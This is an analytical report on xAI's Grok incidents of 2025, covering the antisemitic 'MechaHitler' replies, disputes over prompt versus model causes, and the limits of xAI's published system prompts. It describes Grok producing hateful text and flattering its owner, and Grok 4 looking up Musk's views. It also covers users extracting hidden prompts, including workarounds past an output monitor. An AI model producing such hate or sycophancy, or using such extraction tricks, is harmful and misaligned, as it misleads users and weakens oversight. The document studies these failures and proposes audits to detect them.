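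Mowshowitz also cautioned that the famous replies aren't typical, because people share the most outrageous ones. He added that a screenshot doesn't necessarily show everything Grok received, because a post can contain invisible instructions to it. Grok was still giving some answers that no far-right account would have written, such as that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result.

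### xAI's account of the cause

xAI's apology included a technical explanation, which *groks instructies* reproduces. The company described this sequence:

1. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that handles a request before the model receives it.
2. The update attached eleven old lines to the reply bot's instructions, which xAI had not intended.
3. Three of those lines did the damage. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and not repeat what the post already said.
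4. With these lines in place, Grok put matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.
5. After switching the bot off, xAI deleted the old lines and reran the threads that had gone wrong to check the repair.

The three lines are worse together than they look separately. A bot that must match the tone of a post without repeating it has to add something new in the same spirit. This produces banter in a thread about football, but in a thread of jokes about Jewish surnames it produces another such joke, which the next reply then has to match. Mowshowitz describes a similar spiral, in which a model that has started to write hateful text predicts what a hateful writer would say next.

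xAI said it found the three lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether a behavior disappears. This is the right experiment. If the bad replies stopped when xAI removed the lines and left the weights alone, then the lines were a necessary part of the cause. But xAI did not publish the results, and outsiders could not easily repeat the test, since the lines had never been in the public copy of the prompts.

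The best evidence for xAI's account is that the problem was confined to the reply bot, as would be expected from a fault in code that only the bot uses. xAI said that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and Mowshowitz wrote on July 9 that, by all reports, the private Grok had behaved normally.

The dates fit xAI's explanation less well. On Sunday, more than a day before the update, a user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered "Jewish executives", Wired reported. The question was leading, and the reply was milder than those of July 8 because Grok attributed part of it to critics. But if xAI has given the right time for the update, the old lines can't have caused this reply.

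xAI's treatment of the July 6 line is also odd. The company deleted it on the night of July 8 and then left it out of the apology altogether. Perhaps it was removing anything suspicious before it knew the cause. Yet one of the three lines it went on to blame has nearly the same message, that Grok needn't worry about political correctness. If the old version was harmful, it is hard to see why the new one would have been harmless.

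The explanation also leaves xAI's testing in doubt, because the company did not say whether the July 7 update skipped its usual pre-release tests or passed them. If it skipped them, a likely reason is that engineers saw the update as a change to the surrounding software and not to Grok. xAI's list of remedies included new "observability systems", tools that let engineers see what running software is doing, so perhaps nobody could easily read the finished text the model was getting that night.

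xAI staff noticed the bad replies in the morning but did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. The company said it did so because of "increased abusive usage", which implied that users were at fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI also called the episode an isolated incident. It was the third time in five months that xAI had blamed bad replies on text added to Grok's instructions.

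### Whether Grok or its users started it

Musk also partly blamed users. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", as quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) reports that Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said the bigger question might be whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that had been flawed all along, and that he found trickery the "less interesting" possibility.

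Prodding by users explains much of Grok's behavior. It called itself MechaHitler and called for a second Holocaust when people were trying to make it do such things. Grok also ordinarily tends to agree with its users. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of public exchanges with the bot, includes one in which an angry user complained that X policed small accounts more strictly than a large one. Grok replied, "I get your frustration," and mostly agreed, but concluded that the system was messy and "not a conspiracy". On July 8, Grok agreed with users in the same way but did not correct them.

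The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had initiated some of the antisemitic content itself. The Steinberg exchange supports him, since the user had only asked who the woman was. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also mentions unprompted Nazi references, and The Forward's *How Grok’s Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment* describes aggressive answers to banal questions.

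CBS News reported that several users told Grok it had the wrong woman. Grok acknowledged the mistake more than once but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had simply been copying the tone of the thread, its replies should have become milder once users began correcting it.

xAI could answer that the hateful posts needn't have been in the thread. According to CBS News, the users who corrected Grok also noted that it appeared to be pulling information from far-right troll accounts, which it could have reached through search. xAI's summary, that the bot became "susceptible to existing X user posts", is broad enough to cover this, although the detailed version speaks of posts in the same thread. Once Grok had posted its first antisemitic reply, its own words were also part of the conversation and gave it something to match.

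Even so, Johnston's objection holds against xAI's explanation that Grok was mirroring the thread. Matching the thread's tone can explain why the replies got worse, but not why Grok first brought up a stranger's surname. Of the three instructions xAI blamed, only the one about not being afraid to offend could have caused that without a hateful thread to copy, and only in a model that already associated "politically incorrect" with antisemitism.

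### Prompt or model

xAI said in its apology that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's complaint about "garbage" in the foundation model, after hours of work on the system prompt, carries the same date. If a few stray lines had been the whole problem, deleting them would have fixed it, and he could have gone to bed. He may have meant something wider, though. The same thread of complaint, quoted by Maginative, was about how hard it was to avoid both an excessively left-wing Grok and "mechahitler".

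In its first statement, on the evening of July 8, xAI had also implicated the model. It wrote that it could "update the model where training could be improved" and that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reads this as an admission that the training had weaknesses, and suggests that the bot had no effective filter against hate speech before that day.

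Many outsiders doubted that a prompt change alone could have caused the antisemitic replies. The programmer Ian Bicking called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, arguing that a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison, who reproduced his comment, called it astute. The entry also makes the point that if a prompt edit can make a model reply this way, the model has had too little safety work, which holds even if Bicking was wrong about the cause.

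Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause. He said that relying on one line of a prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the July 6 line would not have had the same effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

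All three commented before the apology, when the only suspicious wording anyone could see was the published line from July 6, so they were judging the wrong text. The eleven lines that xAI disclosed afterwards are stronger, especially the order to reflect the tone of a post. But much of Bicking's argument still applies. Those lines contain no instruction to be antisemitic, and a well-trained model told to match a user's tone should stop well short of recommending genocide.

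Tests by the New York Times, summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, show that prompt edits can easily change some of Grok's opinions, but not all of them. After the July 6 edit, Grok reversed its answer on political violence and associated more of it with the left. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

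A prompt can have a much larger effect on a model that already has a bad tendency. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that earlier training had left inclined to identify as Hitler. With no system prompt, the models did so in 31% of cases. The harmless-looking line "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised this to 69%, while the equally harmless-looking "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered it to zero. The experiment doesn't show that Grok had any such tendency, but it does show that a prompt and a model's existing tendencies can cause such replies together.

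Some people guessed that xAI had altered Grok's weights by training it on replies to a post in which Musk had asked for "divisive facts". Mowshowitz raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in general. He thought the natural presumption was that fine-tuning was responsible and that the prompt changes contributed.

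Others suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. Max Read reported in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that Walls leaned toward this view because Grok had written a reply about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as Musk. Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions, so an early copy might well have replied as if it were him. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who also thought a "soft launch" likely and expected that a proper fix would require retraining.

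An anonymous source who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information, a technology news site, that the underlying model probably had no Nazi leanings. The source thought the version on X lacked some basic controls that companies usually add after the main training run. Tangermann relayed the claim in *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power*.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the evidence shows |
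|---|---|---|
| The old lines alone | Trouble begins after 11 p.m. on July 7, stays in the reply bot and follows hateful threads | The private app was fine, but Grok blamed "Jewish executives" on July 6 and raised Steinberg's surname unasked |
| Users baited Grok | Neutral questions get normal answers | This fits the later replies, but not the first one about Steinberg |
| New weights on X only | The private app stays normal, and the repair needs other weights | The app was normal and the bot was back within days, which is possible if xAI reloaded older weights |
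| A weakly trained model that the instructions set off | Mild wording has extreme effects, and prompt edits only partly repair them | This fits nearly everything, but nobody has published a comparison with another model under the same instructions |

The last explanation looks best. The old instructions were probably the trigger, because the replies became much worse in the hours after the update while the private app was unaffected. But the model that received them had already blamed Jewish executives for Hollywood, and xAI had just told it to worry less about being politically incorrect. xAI's claim that the update was independent of the underlying model is probably true of what changed at 11 p.m. on July 7, but it doesn't explain well why so small a change had such a large effect. The case that the bot on X was running new weights is weaker, because it rests mainly on one odd reply and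 one anonymous source, though xAI could easily rule it out by saying which model the bot was running.

### The aftermath, and Grok 4's surname

Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after its replies included insults to President Erdogan. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the replies "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on the morning of July 9, but didn't say whether Grok was a reason.

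By the weekend the reply bot was back, and some users were asking for MechaHitler to return. Grok replied that xAI had fixed a bug that had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". These replies repeated the company's explanation, as Grok's replies had in May, so they are not additional evidence for it.

Grok 4 then sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. In the explanation that Willison copied on July 15, xAI attributed these answers to the model's web searches, which had picked up the viral meme. News about the reply bot's posts had entered Grok 4's search results, so the name could spread to it without a new instruction or retraining.

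This makes later uses of the name hard to interpret. A reply containing "MechaHitler" on July 8 was a sign that something was wrong with the bot's instructions or its model, but a week later the word could simply have come from text about itself that Grok had retrieved.

xAI fixed the surname answers with another addition to the prompt. When a question concerns Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences, the new lines said, outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and Grok should avoid searching them. xAI later added the words "even when asked". The rule keeps out the meme, but it also covers accurate reporting, so a user who asked Grok 4 why it had praised Hitler would have been asking a model with instructions not to look it up.

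## What publishing the prompts shows and misses

After the South Africa replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, and had done so by May 16, 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that this should restrain a rogue employee because nobody can tamper with a public prompt "without everyone knowing". That only works if the public copy matches the text Grok receives, and in July it became clear that the two could differ.

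### What xAI published

The prompts are on GitHub in a repository called grok-prompts, a folder of files with a record of each saved change, or commit. According to Volcengine, it first contained the instructions for the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, the Grok Explain feature on X and the reply bot. By November, xAI had added Grok 4 and a set of "injected prefix prompts", according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. xAI puts these prefix prompts in front of requests from outside developers whose software uses Grok.

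Few of xAI's competitors publish as much. Of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute compared, six (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024, nine months before xAI, but they apply only to the Claude website and phone apps and leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

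GitHub shows the date of each commit and the lines it added and removed, so in July 2025 outsiders could read xAI's fixes to Grok 4 word for word. Willison found that, to stop the model from looking up Musk's opinions, xAI had added a rule that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". The history also still showed the July 6 line about politically incorrect claims after xAI had deleted it.

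Reporters used the repository again in January 2026, during complaints about sexual images of minors. Ars Technica reported, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, that the published safety rules prohibited help with child sexual abuse material but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. That instruction seems to have been authorized. Publishing the prompts is a good way to expose bad wording that the company approved and saw no reason to hide.

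### Why a rogue edit would be missing

xAI updated the repository by hand. Suppose an employee changes the live prompt at 3:15 in the morning, as somebody did in May. The edit becomes public only if the employee, or a colleague who knows about it, also copies it into the file on GitHub. Otherwise the approved wording stays there, and a user who goes looking for the cause of the strange replies finds a perfectly ordinary prompt. The repository is a record of the changes that staff chose to publish, and an unauthorized change is the one least likely to be among them.

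The published record was also incomplete in July, though no one had hidden anything. Willison found that the repository's history did not include the instructions xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. xAI described those instructions as old, so they may have gone out of use before the repository opened. The incomplete record misled people who relied on it, including Willison, who at first blamed the July 6 wording.

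Some programmers were already skeptical in a Hacker News discussion of the launch, which frontpage reproduces. They recalled that the company had similarly published X's recommendation code and then not updated it for nearly two years. One wrote that nothing proved the published prompts were the only ones in use.

Even an up-to-date file would not contain everything the model reads. Besides blanks to fill in, the Grok 3 template has settings that add or remove lines. A line about searching the web appears unless disable_search is on, and several lines about remembering past conversations appear only if enable_memory is on. These two settings alone allow four different prompts, and the repository doesn't show which users get which. An employee could change the prompts for a group of users without editing the template.

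The repository also leaves out the search code, the filters and the weights. A change to one of these may have caused the softer answers about Musk that The Decoder noticed in April 2025. The AI Futures Project worried that a company with a long-term plan to sway opinion could train the model to do so, which would be subtler than any prompt edit and would bypass prompt transparency.

The group therefore also wants companies to publish their model specs, which set out the values a company is trying to instill through training. OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less published theirs by May 2025. However, a spec wouldn't expose an unauthorized change to the weights, because it describes only what the company intended.

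A company could also publish a false prompt. The AI Futures Project answers that regulators and investors punish outright lies more harshly than silence, and that an employee who knew of the lie could report it, ideally with legal protection and a reward. This is a reasonable answer to a lie by the company, which usually needs several people to keep quiet. It helps less against one employee acting alone, because nobody else at the company knows the public prompt is wrong.

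### Comparing the published prompt with extracted text

Users can check the public copy by getting Grok to print its instructions, a technique called prompt extraction. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a Hacker News thread from July 2025, Willison gave three reasons for trusting the results: different people using different tricks get the same text, models are very good at repeating text from their recent input, and he had not yet seen an invented prompt fool people.

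Another user objected that a prompt could include a decoy for Grok to print on request, along with an instruction to hide the rest. Willison was confident that somebody would eventually extract the hidden part. Users had been extracting prompts that contained secrecy instructions since at least February 2023, when they extracted the one for Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

His point about different people holds only if they got the text independently. That is doubtful for the South Africa instruction, because Grok could have picked it up from posts on X.

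Copies of the Grok 3 prompt from before May 16 make a better test, because the official file wasn't yet there for Grok to find. phrawzty (2025) posted one as *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*. Another, *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), is dated May 4 and comes from a collection of leaked prompts. The same collection's April 23 entry, also called *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), is useless for a close comparison because Grok had summarized its instructions under headings such as "Identity" and "Tools" instead of copying them out.

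| Part of the prompt | xAI's template, May 16 | phrawzty, April 27 | *Grok 3 System Prompt*, May 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are Grok 3 built by xAI." | "You are Grok 3, built by xAI." | Same as the template |
| Uploaded files | "uploaded by user including images, pdfs" | "uploaded by users, including images, PDFs" | Same as the template |
| Memory | "You have memory. This means", if the switch is on | "You have memory, which means" | Missing |

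The May 4 copy matches the template's opening, including the awkward phrase "uploaded by user" and the lowercase "pdfs". A model inventing a plausible prompt is unlikely to have made the same slips, so the extraction worked. xAI also deserves some credit, because Grok had been using the opening lines that the company published twelve days later.

A memory switch in the template explains the missing memory lines, so they are not evidence of a deletion. The differences in the April 27 copy are small grammar corrections. It's more likely that Grok made them while copying the prompt than that xAI reworded it during the following week. The published file is named grok3_official0330_p1.j2, and if "0330" stands for March 30, the clumsy wording is older than either copy.

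A mismatch alone therefore proves little. Before suspecting an insider, an outsider has to rule out a switch or a filled-in blank in the template, a copying change made by the model, and an outdated public file. The best evidence of a hidden instruction would be a substantive sentence that several users extracted in different ways and that the template could not produce. Even then, the outsider would know only that the live prompt and the public one differed. An employee might have inserted the sentence secretly, or the company might have approved it without publishing it.

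A match isn't conclusive either, because it covers only one user's prompt at one moment. Other users, or the separate step that analyzes a post for the reply bot, may receive different text.

### The dispute over Grok 4 Heavy

Users can't extract a system prompt from a model that won't print it, and in July 2025 that seemed to be true of Grok 4 Heavy. This version spends longer on each question than ordinary Grok 4 and was then available only to subscribers paying $300 a month. Jeremy Howard, known for his machine learning courses, passed on a report from an anonymous subscriber, and Willison wrote it up on July 12. When the subscriber asked for the system prompt, Heavy worked for 98 seconds and then replied that it was unable to show it. The subscriber then asked whether the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy replied, "Yes."

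This was awkward for xAI because Babuschkin had emphasized in a February post on X that its prompts were open. By July the post was gone, and Willison had to rely on Howard's screenshot.

Howard was sure that xAI was hiding the prompt on purpose. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, he wrote that Heavy would sometimes begin to print it before a monitoring program cancelled the output partway through. He said the program also blocked attempts to extract the prompt in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

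Willison then added a more innocent explanation to his post. Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags (labels in angle brackets), and the chat page may have failed to display text that included them. A user, 0xSMW, had told Heavy to write the tags with underscores instead, and after five minutes got text that began "You are Grok, a curious AI".

That text may not be Heavy's prompt either. Willison pointed out that Heavy could have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web. The copy in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* begins differently, with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", so Heavy probably didn't get its text from there. But other Grok prompts were online, and it might have copied one of those.

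The display fault is a good explanation for answers that broke off halfway. It doesn't explain Heavy's replies that it was unable to show the prompt, and it shouldn't affect base64 text, which has no angle brackets for a web page to misinterpret. Howard's explanation fits those details better, though he seems to have relied on somebody else's tests, and a model can refuse such a request without an instruction to do so. The "Yes" is very weak evidence, because the question suggested the answer. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing Heavy's prompt, but Heavy isn't named among the products that the Future of Life Institute found in the repository that November.

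### The repository after the summer of 2025

The updates soon became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page still showed September 2 as the date of the latest change, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, in the meantime. xAI had invited the public to review its prompts, and the page listed 46 open comments and 25 open proposals for edits.

Another update followed in about November. Ars Technica found in January 2026 that the safety rules were two months old. Around the end of May, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last commit as six months old.

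By then Willison had apparently stopped counting xAI as a publisher of prompts. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He didn't say why he left out xAI, but five months without a commit would be a good reason.

The company has released newer models since then. AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* (2026) gives August 12 as the release date of Grok 4.6. Unless the company has resumed updating the public prompts since the spring, they belong to older models and can't be used to check the current model's instructions.

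The company did publish the prompts of one other product, Grok Build, in July 2026. The program writes software on the user's own computer. Users had discovered that it could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage, and after the outcry the company released the program's entire source code, nearly 845,000 lines, including the system prompt. As Willison noted, the code all arrived in a single commit, so there is no record of the prompt's earlier wording. But users who build and run the program from the published code know which prompt their copy sends, which was never possible with grok-prompts, though the company's servers could still add text.

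### What would make the public copy a check on insiders

In July 2025, Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI put a new prompt into use. In the simplest design, one release program would both publish and activate prompts, and it would not activate any text it hadn't published. The February rule and the May instruction would then have been on GitHub within minutes of going live, provided the program covered every prompt in the system. xAI would also have to stop employees from editing live prompts directly, for example by having its servers load prompts only from the published file.

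This wouldn't have exposed the July lines, which came from a code update, not an edit to the template. To expose those, the software would have to publish the finished text, with the blanks filled, the switches applied and users' own words removed.

The AI Futures Project accepts that companies may need to black out some passages of their prompts, such as a list of dangerous bomb-making techniques, if they justify the cut and give the public a reason to trust it. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, signatories include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to the Future of Life Institute. But an employee can change a prompt the day after such a report.

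A signed log would also record who approved each change. Each approver signs the exact wording with a secret cryptographic key, and the release software rejects any text without a second person's signature. Each entry also contains a short fingerprint, called a hash, computed from the contents of the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who kept a copy of the log can prove that it was changed.

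GitHub repositories already link their commits in this way. Other users had made 358 copies of grok-prompts by late October 2025, so xAI could hardly have rewritten the repository's history unnoticed. The commit dates are less secure because anyone can fake them. Willison did so openly, for convenience, in his 2026 comparison of Claude's prompts, when he had software build a history with "fake commit dates" that matched the days of publication. A log meant as evidence therefore needs timestamps from a source outside the company's control.

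Outsiders could have used such a log to check Babuschkin's statement that the employee behind the February rule had asked nobody at the company for confirmation. The log would be less useful against pressure from above, because it would contain the same signature whether the reviewer agreed with the change or gave in to the owner.

A company could run both systems and still send the model something else. To rule that out, an outside auditor needs access to the live system. The auditor would pick real requests at random and compare the finished text that reached the model with the public template. An instruction that went into every request would turn up in the first one. If an instruction reaches only a share *p* of requests, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* random requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, about 300 requests give a 95% chance of finding it. If *p* is 0.1%,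 the auditor needs about 3,000, which is still far fewer than the reply bot was handling every hour in the autumn of 2025. Software could do most of the comparing and pass the mismatches to a person.

The auditor has to draw the sample of requests, since a company that chose them could leave out the bad ones. The text also has to be copied at the last step before it reaches the model, because an earlier copy could miss lines that code added afterwards, as happened in July. The main drawback is that a random sample of Grok's traffic would include people's private chats.

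The same auditor could record a hash of the weights and check it between announced releases. A different hash would show that somebody had changed the model, but not how the change affected its behavior. To find that out, the auditor would have to question Grok and read its replies, much as users do.

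## Why some internal changes show in replies and others do not

Users caught the 2025 changes by reading Grok's replies, where the problems were unusually easy to spot. In May, Grok answered a question about a shortstop with a paragraph on farm attacks in South Africa. A reader could see that something had gone wrong without knowing anything about xAI or South Africa. Platformer wrote that such irrelevant replies were all but certain to make the change backfire.

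Other circumstances helped expose the changes. The May instruction affected replies on all kinds of subjects, so users had many chances to notice it. Because the replies were public, strangers could see and share them. People on X already argue about race and genocide, and reporters follow those arguments. Grok also tended to repeat its instructions when asked, which is how a user found the February rule.

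A change without these features could go unnoticed for months. For example, an employee might make Grok slightly favor one brand of car when people ask the private app what to buy. The answers would be on topic, only the person asking would read them, and nobody would think to ask Grok about its instructions. The change would still leave an output trace, meaning anything in a model's replies that lets an outsider tell that something inside the company has changed. But finding it would require comparing many answers from before and after the change.

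### The notice-rate model

A simple formula puts these circumstances together:

notices per hour = replies per hour × share affected × chance that an affected reply is noticed and reported

The numbers in both of these cases are invented.

| | A conspicuous change | A rare and subtle change |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per hour | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share affected | 30% | 0.01% |
| Affected replies per hour | 3,000 | 1 |
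| Chance of notice and report | 1% | 0.1% |
| Notices per hour | 30 | 0.001 |
| Average wait for a notice | 2 minutes | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks |

The two changes differ by a factor of 30,000, mostly because of the share of replies each one affects rather than how observant readers are.

The visibility probability, which is the chance that outsiders notice an internal failure through the model's replies, also depends on how long the change stays live. If outsiders notice the change at random times, at an average of *N* times an hour, and it is live for *t* hours, the chance that it is noticed at least once is 1 − e^(−*Nt*). For the conspicuous change, this passes 99% within ten minutes. For the subtle one, it is 1.6% after sixteen hours, about as long as the July update was live, and 15% after a week. A company that quietly corrects a subtle mistake within a few days will probably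 never hear about it from users.

Even that is optimistic, because one report is rarely enough. If only one user complains of an odd reply, people will probably dismiss it as normal for a chatbot. If it takes five reports for anyone to see a pattern, the subtle change lasts about seven months on average.

Public posting affects the last term of the formula. Suppose one reader in a thousand would report a certain kind of bad reply. In the private app, a reply has one reader, so the chance of a report is 0.1%. If twenty people see it on X, which is roughly typical for the reply bot, the chance is about 2%. It is much higher for the few replies that spread widely.

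The formula treats its terms as fixed, but they change. When a strange reply spreads, other users try to get more like it, so both the share affected and the number of people looking for problems rise. This happened in July and again in November. Detection can also be slower than the formula predicts. At thirty notices an hour, complaints about South Africa should have started within minutes of the May change, but the known reports came much later in the day. The formula can therefore distinguish a change that users will find in an hour from one they will find in a year, but it can't predict exactly when they will find it.

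The February change shows that a change affecting only a small share of replies can still be discovered if the users who see those replies are likely to notice it. Questions about misinformation were probably a tiny part of Grok's work, but some of the people asking them were already wondering whether xAI protected its owner. A user who got Grok to print the rule about Musk and Trump was almost certain to notice it.

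### The New York Times analysis of Grok's politics

A slant in political answers is much harder to notice than an off-topic paragraph, because someone who asks about taxes and gets a somewhat conservative answer can't compare it with the one Grok would have given a month earlier.

In September 2025, the New York Times made that comparison. According to The Decoder, the Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a research organization that runs opinion surveys. They put the questions to Grok through the API, the interface for outside software, each time adding one of the system prompts that xAI had used that year before the question. This let them compare Grok's answers under the May and July prompts. They asked the questions repeatedly and collected thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media (2025), which interviewed one of the reporters.

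The repetition was necessary because a model's answers vary. If an edit raises the share of right-leaning answers to a question from 50% to 60%, a tester needs nearly 400 answers under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. An ordinary user asks the question once, and one answer is not enough to detect the change.

Grok's answers moved to the right overall between May and July, but not steadily. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic replies pushed the answers sharply to the left, and that the company reversed this within days. The Decoder relays an example from the Times that fits this reversal. On July 8, Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite". By July 11, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.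 On July 15, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

The direction of the change also depended on the subject. According to heise, Grok became more conservative on economic and civic questions and more left-wing on social ones, so the gap between them grew. A user who asked mostly about abortion and one who asked mostly about regulation could have drawn opposite conclusions about what xAI was doing, each consistent with the answers they had seen.

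The public could follow one change as it happened. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk posted that he would fix the answer by morning. New England Public Media reported that the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favorite concerns. Without his post, the new answer would have looked like an ordinary chatbot opinion.

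The Times also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that much of the slant came from the prompts, and such evidence would be hard to get by reading replies on X.

The reporters could re-create an older Grok only because xAI had published its prompts, and the edits they tracked were official ones. A test built from the published prompts would have missed the stray lines behind the July replies. It would also miss a change to the weights, unless someone had saved answers from before the change.

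### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

The app displays Grok 4's search log, so within days of the model's launch in July 2025, users found that it was looking up Musk's opinions. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), Jeremy Howard was the first to document this. When he asked about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch then got similar results on several other subjects.

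In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and then answered "Israel". The answer alone would not have shown that Grok had consulted Musk's posts, because a chatbot that had never heard of him might have given the same one.

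Grok 4 also did not search for Musk's views every time. Another user's Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead, and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", he got a long comparison with a table. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that a question about the best type of mango did not trigger a search for Musk's views. Someone who tested Grok 4 only with the mango question or the "who should one support" wording would have missed the problem.

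There is no sign that anyone at xAI made an improper change here. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behavior was unintended, and xAI treated it as a fault of the model. In a comment in its prompt file, the company wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so the new prompt line was a stopgap. The behavior was harder to detect because it came from training, the prompt contained no instruction for users to extract, and the final answers looked ordinary. If xAI had hidden the search log, the behavior might have lasted much longer.

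### The flattery of November 2025

In November, Grok began to praise Musk excessively. It wrote that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok also said it would have picked him over Peyton Manning in the 1998 football draft and considered him a better communist than Stalin. xAI then began to delete the more embarrassing posts.

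Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that users had tricked it. Some of the questions were certainly bait, such as how Musk would do as a communist. But Engadget pointed out that others were straightforward, such as who the greatest person in modern history was. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* (2025) also describes a test in which users asked the same question but replaced Musk's name with Bill Gates's or somebody else's. Grok was often far more critical. If the wording had tricked Grok, it should have done so for Gates as well, so Musk's explanation doesn't fit these results very well.

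xAI admitted no internal change that would explain the praise. When Engadget sent questions, the company replied that "Legacy Media Lies". It had, however, just released a new model. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch announcement of November 17, describes a "silent rollout" from November 1 to 14, during which xAI gave early builds to a growing share of users on X, on grok.com and in the phone apps. The new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons against the old one. For two weeks, then, people were talking to a different model without being told. This was a normal and authorized way to test a product, and it shows that replacing the whole model can pass for everyday variation.

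The new weights are an obvious possible cause of the flattery, but a change to the prompts is another. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, an article from The Verge, noted that the private chatbot did not share the reply bot's enthusiasm, and that xAI had updated its published prompts three days earlier. Grok 4.1 was running in both places, so the difference suggests a cause specific to the reply bot, such as its instructions. The best guess is probably that the model was inclined to favor Musk and the instructions on X brought this out. Users noticed the flattery within about three days of the launch, but nobody outside xAI can confirm its cause.

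Grok's flattery of Musk had some of the features that made the May replies easy to notice. It was public and very funny, and it concerned the owner of the site. If Grok had praised Musk only a little more warmly than it praised Gates, users would have needed something like the Times's 41 questions to show the difference.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August 2025, by contrast, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained for weeks while the company had trouble working out whether anything was wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that three faults in the software and servers that run Claude were making some of its answers worse. No one had tampered with the model.

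| Fault | Went live | What users got | Known extent | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Poorer answers | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | A small subset of users | September 2 |
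| A bug in how the software picks the next word | August 25 or 26 | Poorly chosen words | Confirmed for the Haiku 3.5 model, suspected for two others | September 4 and 12 |

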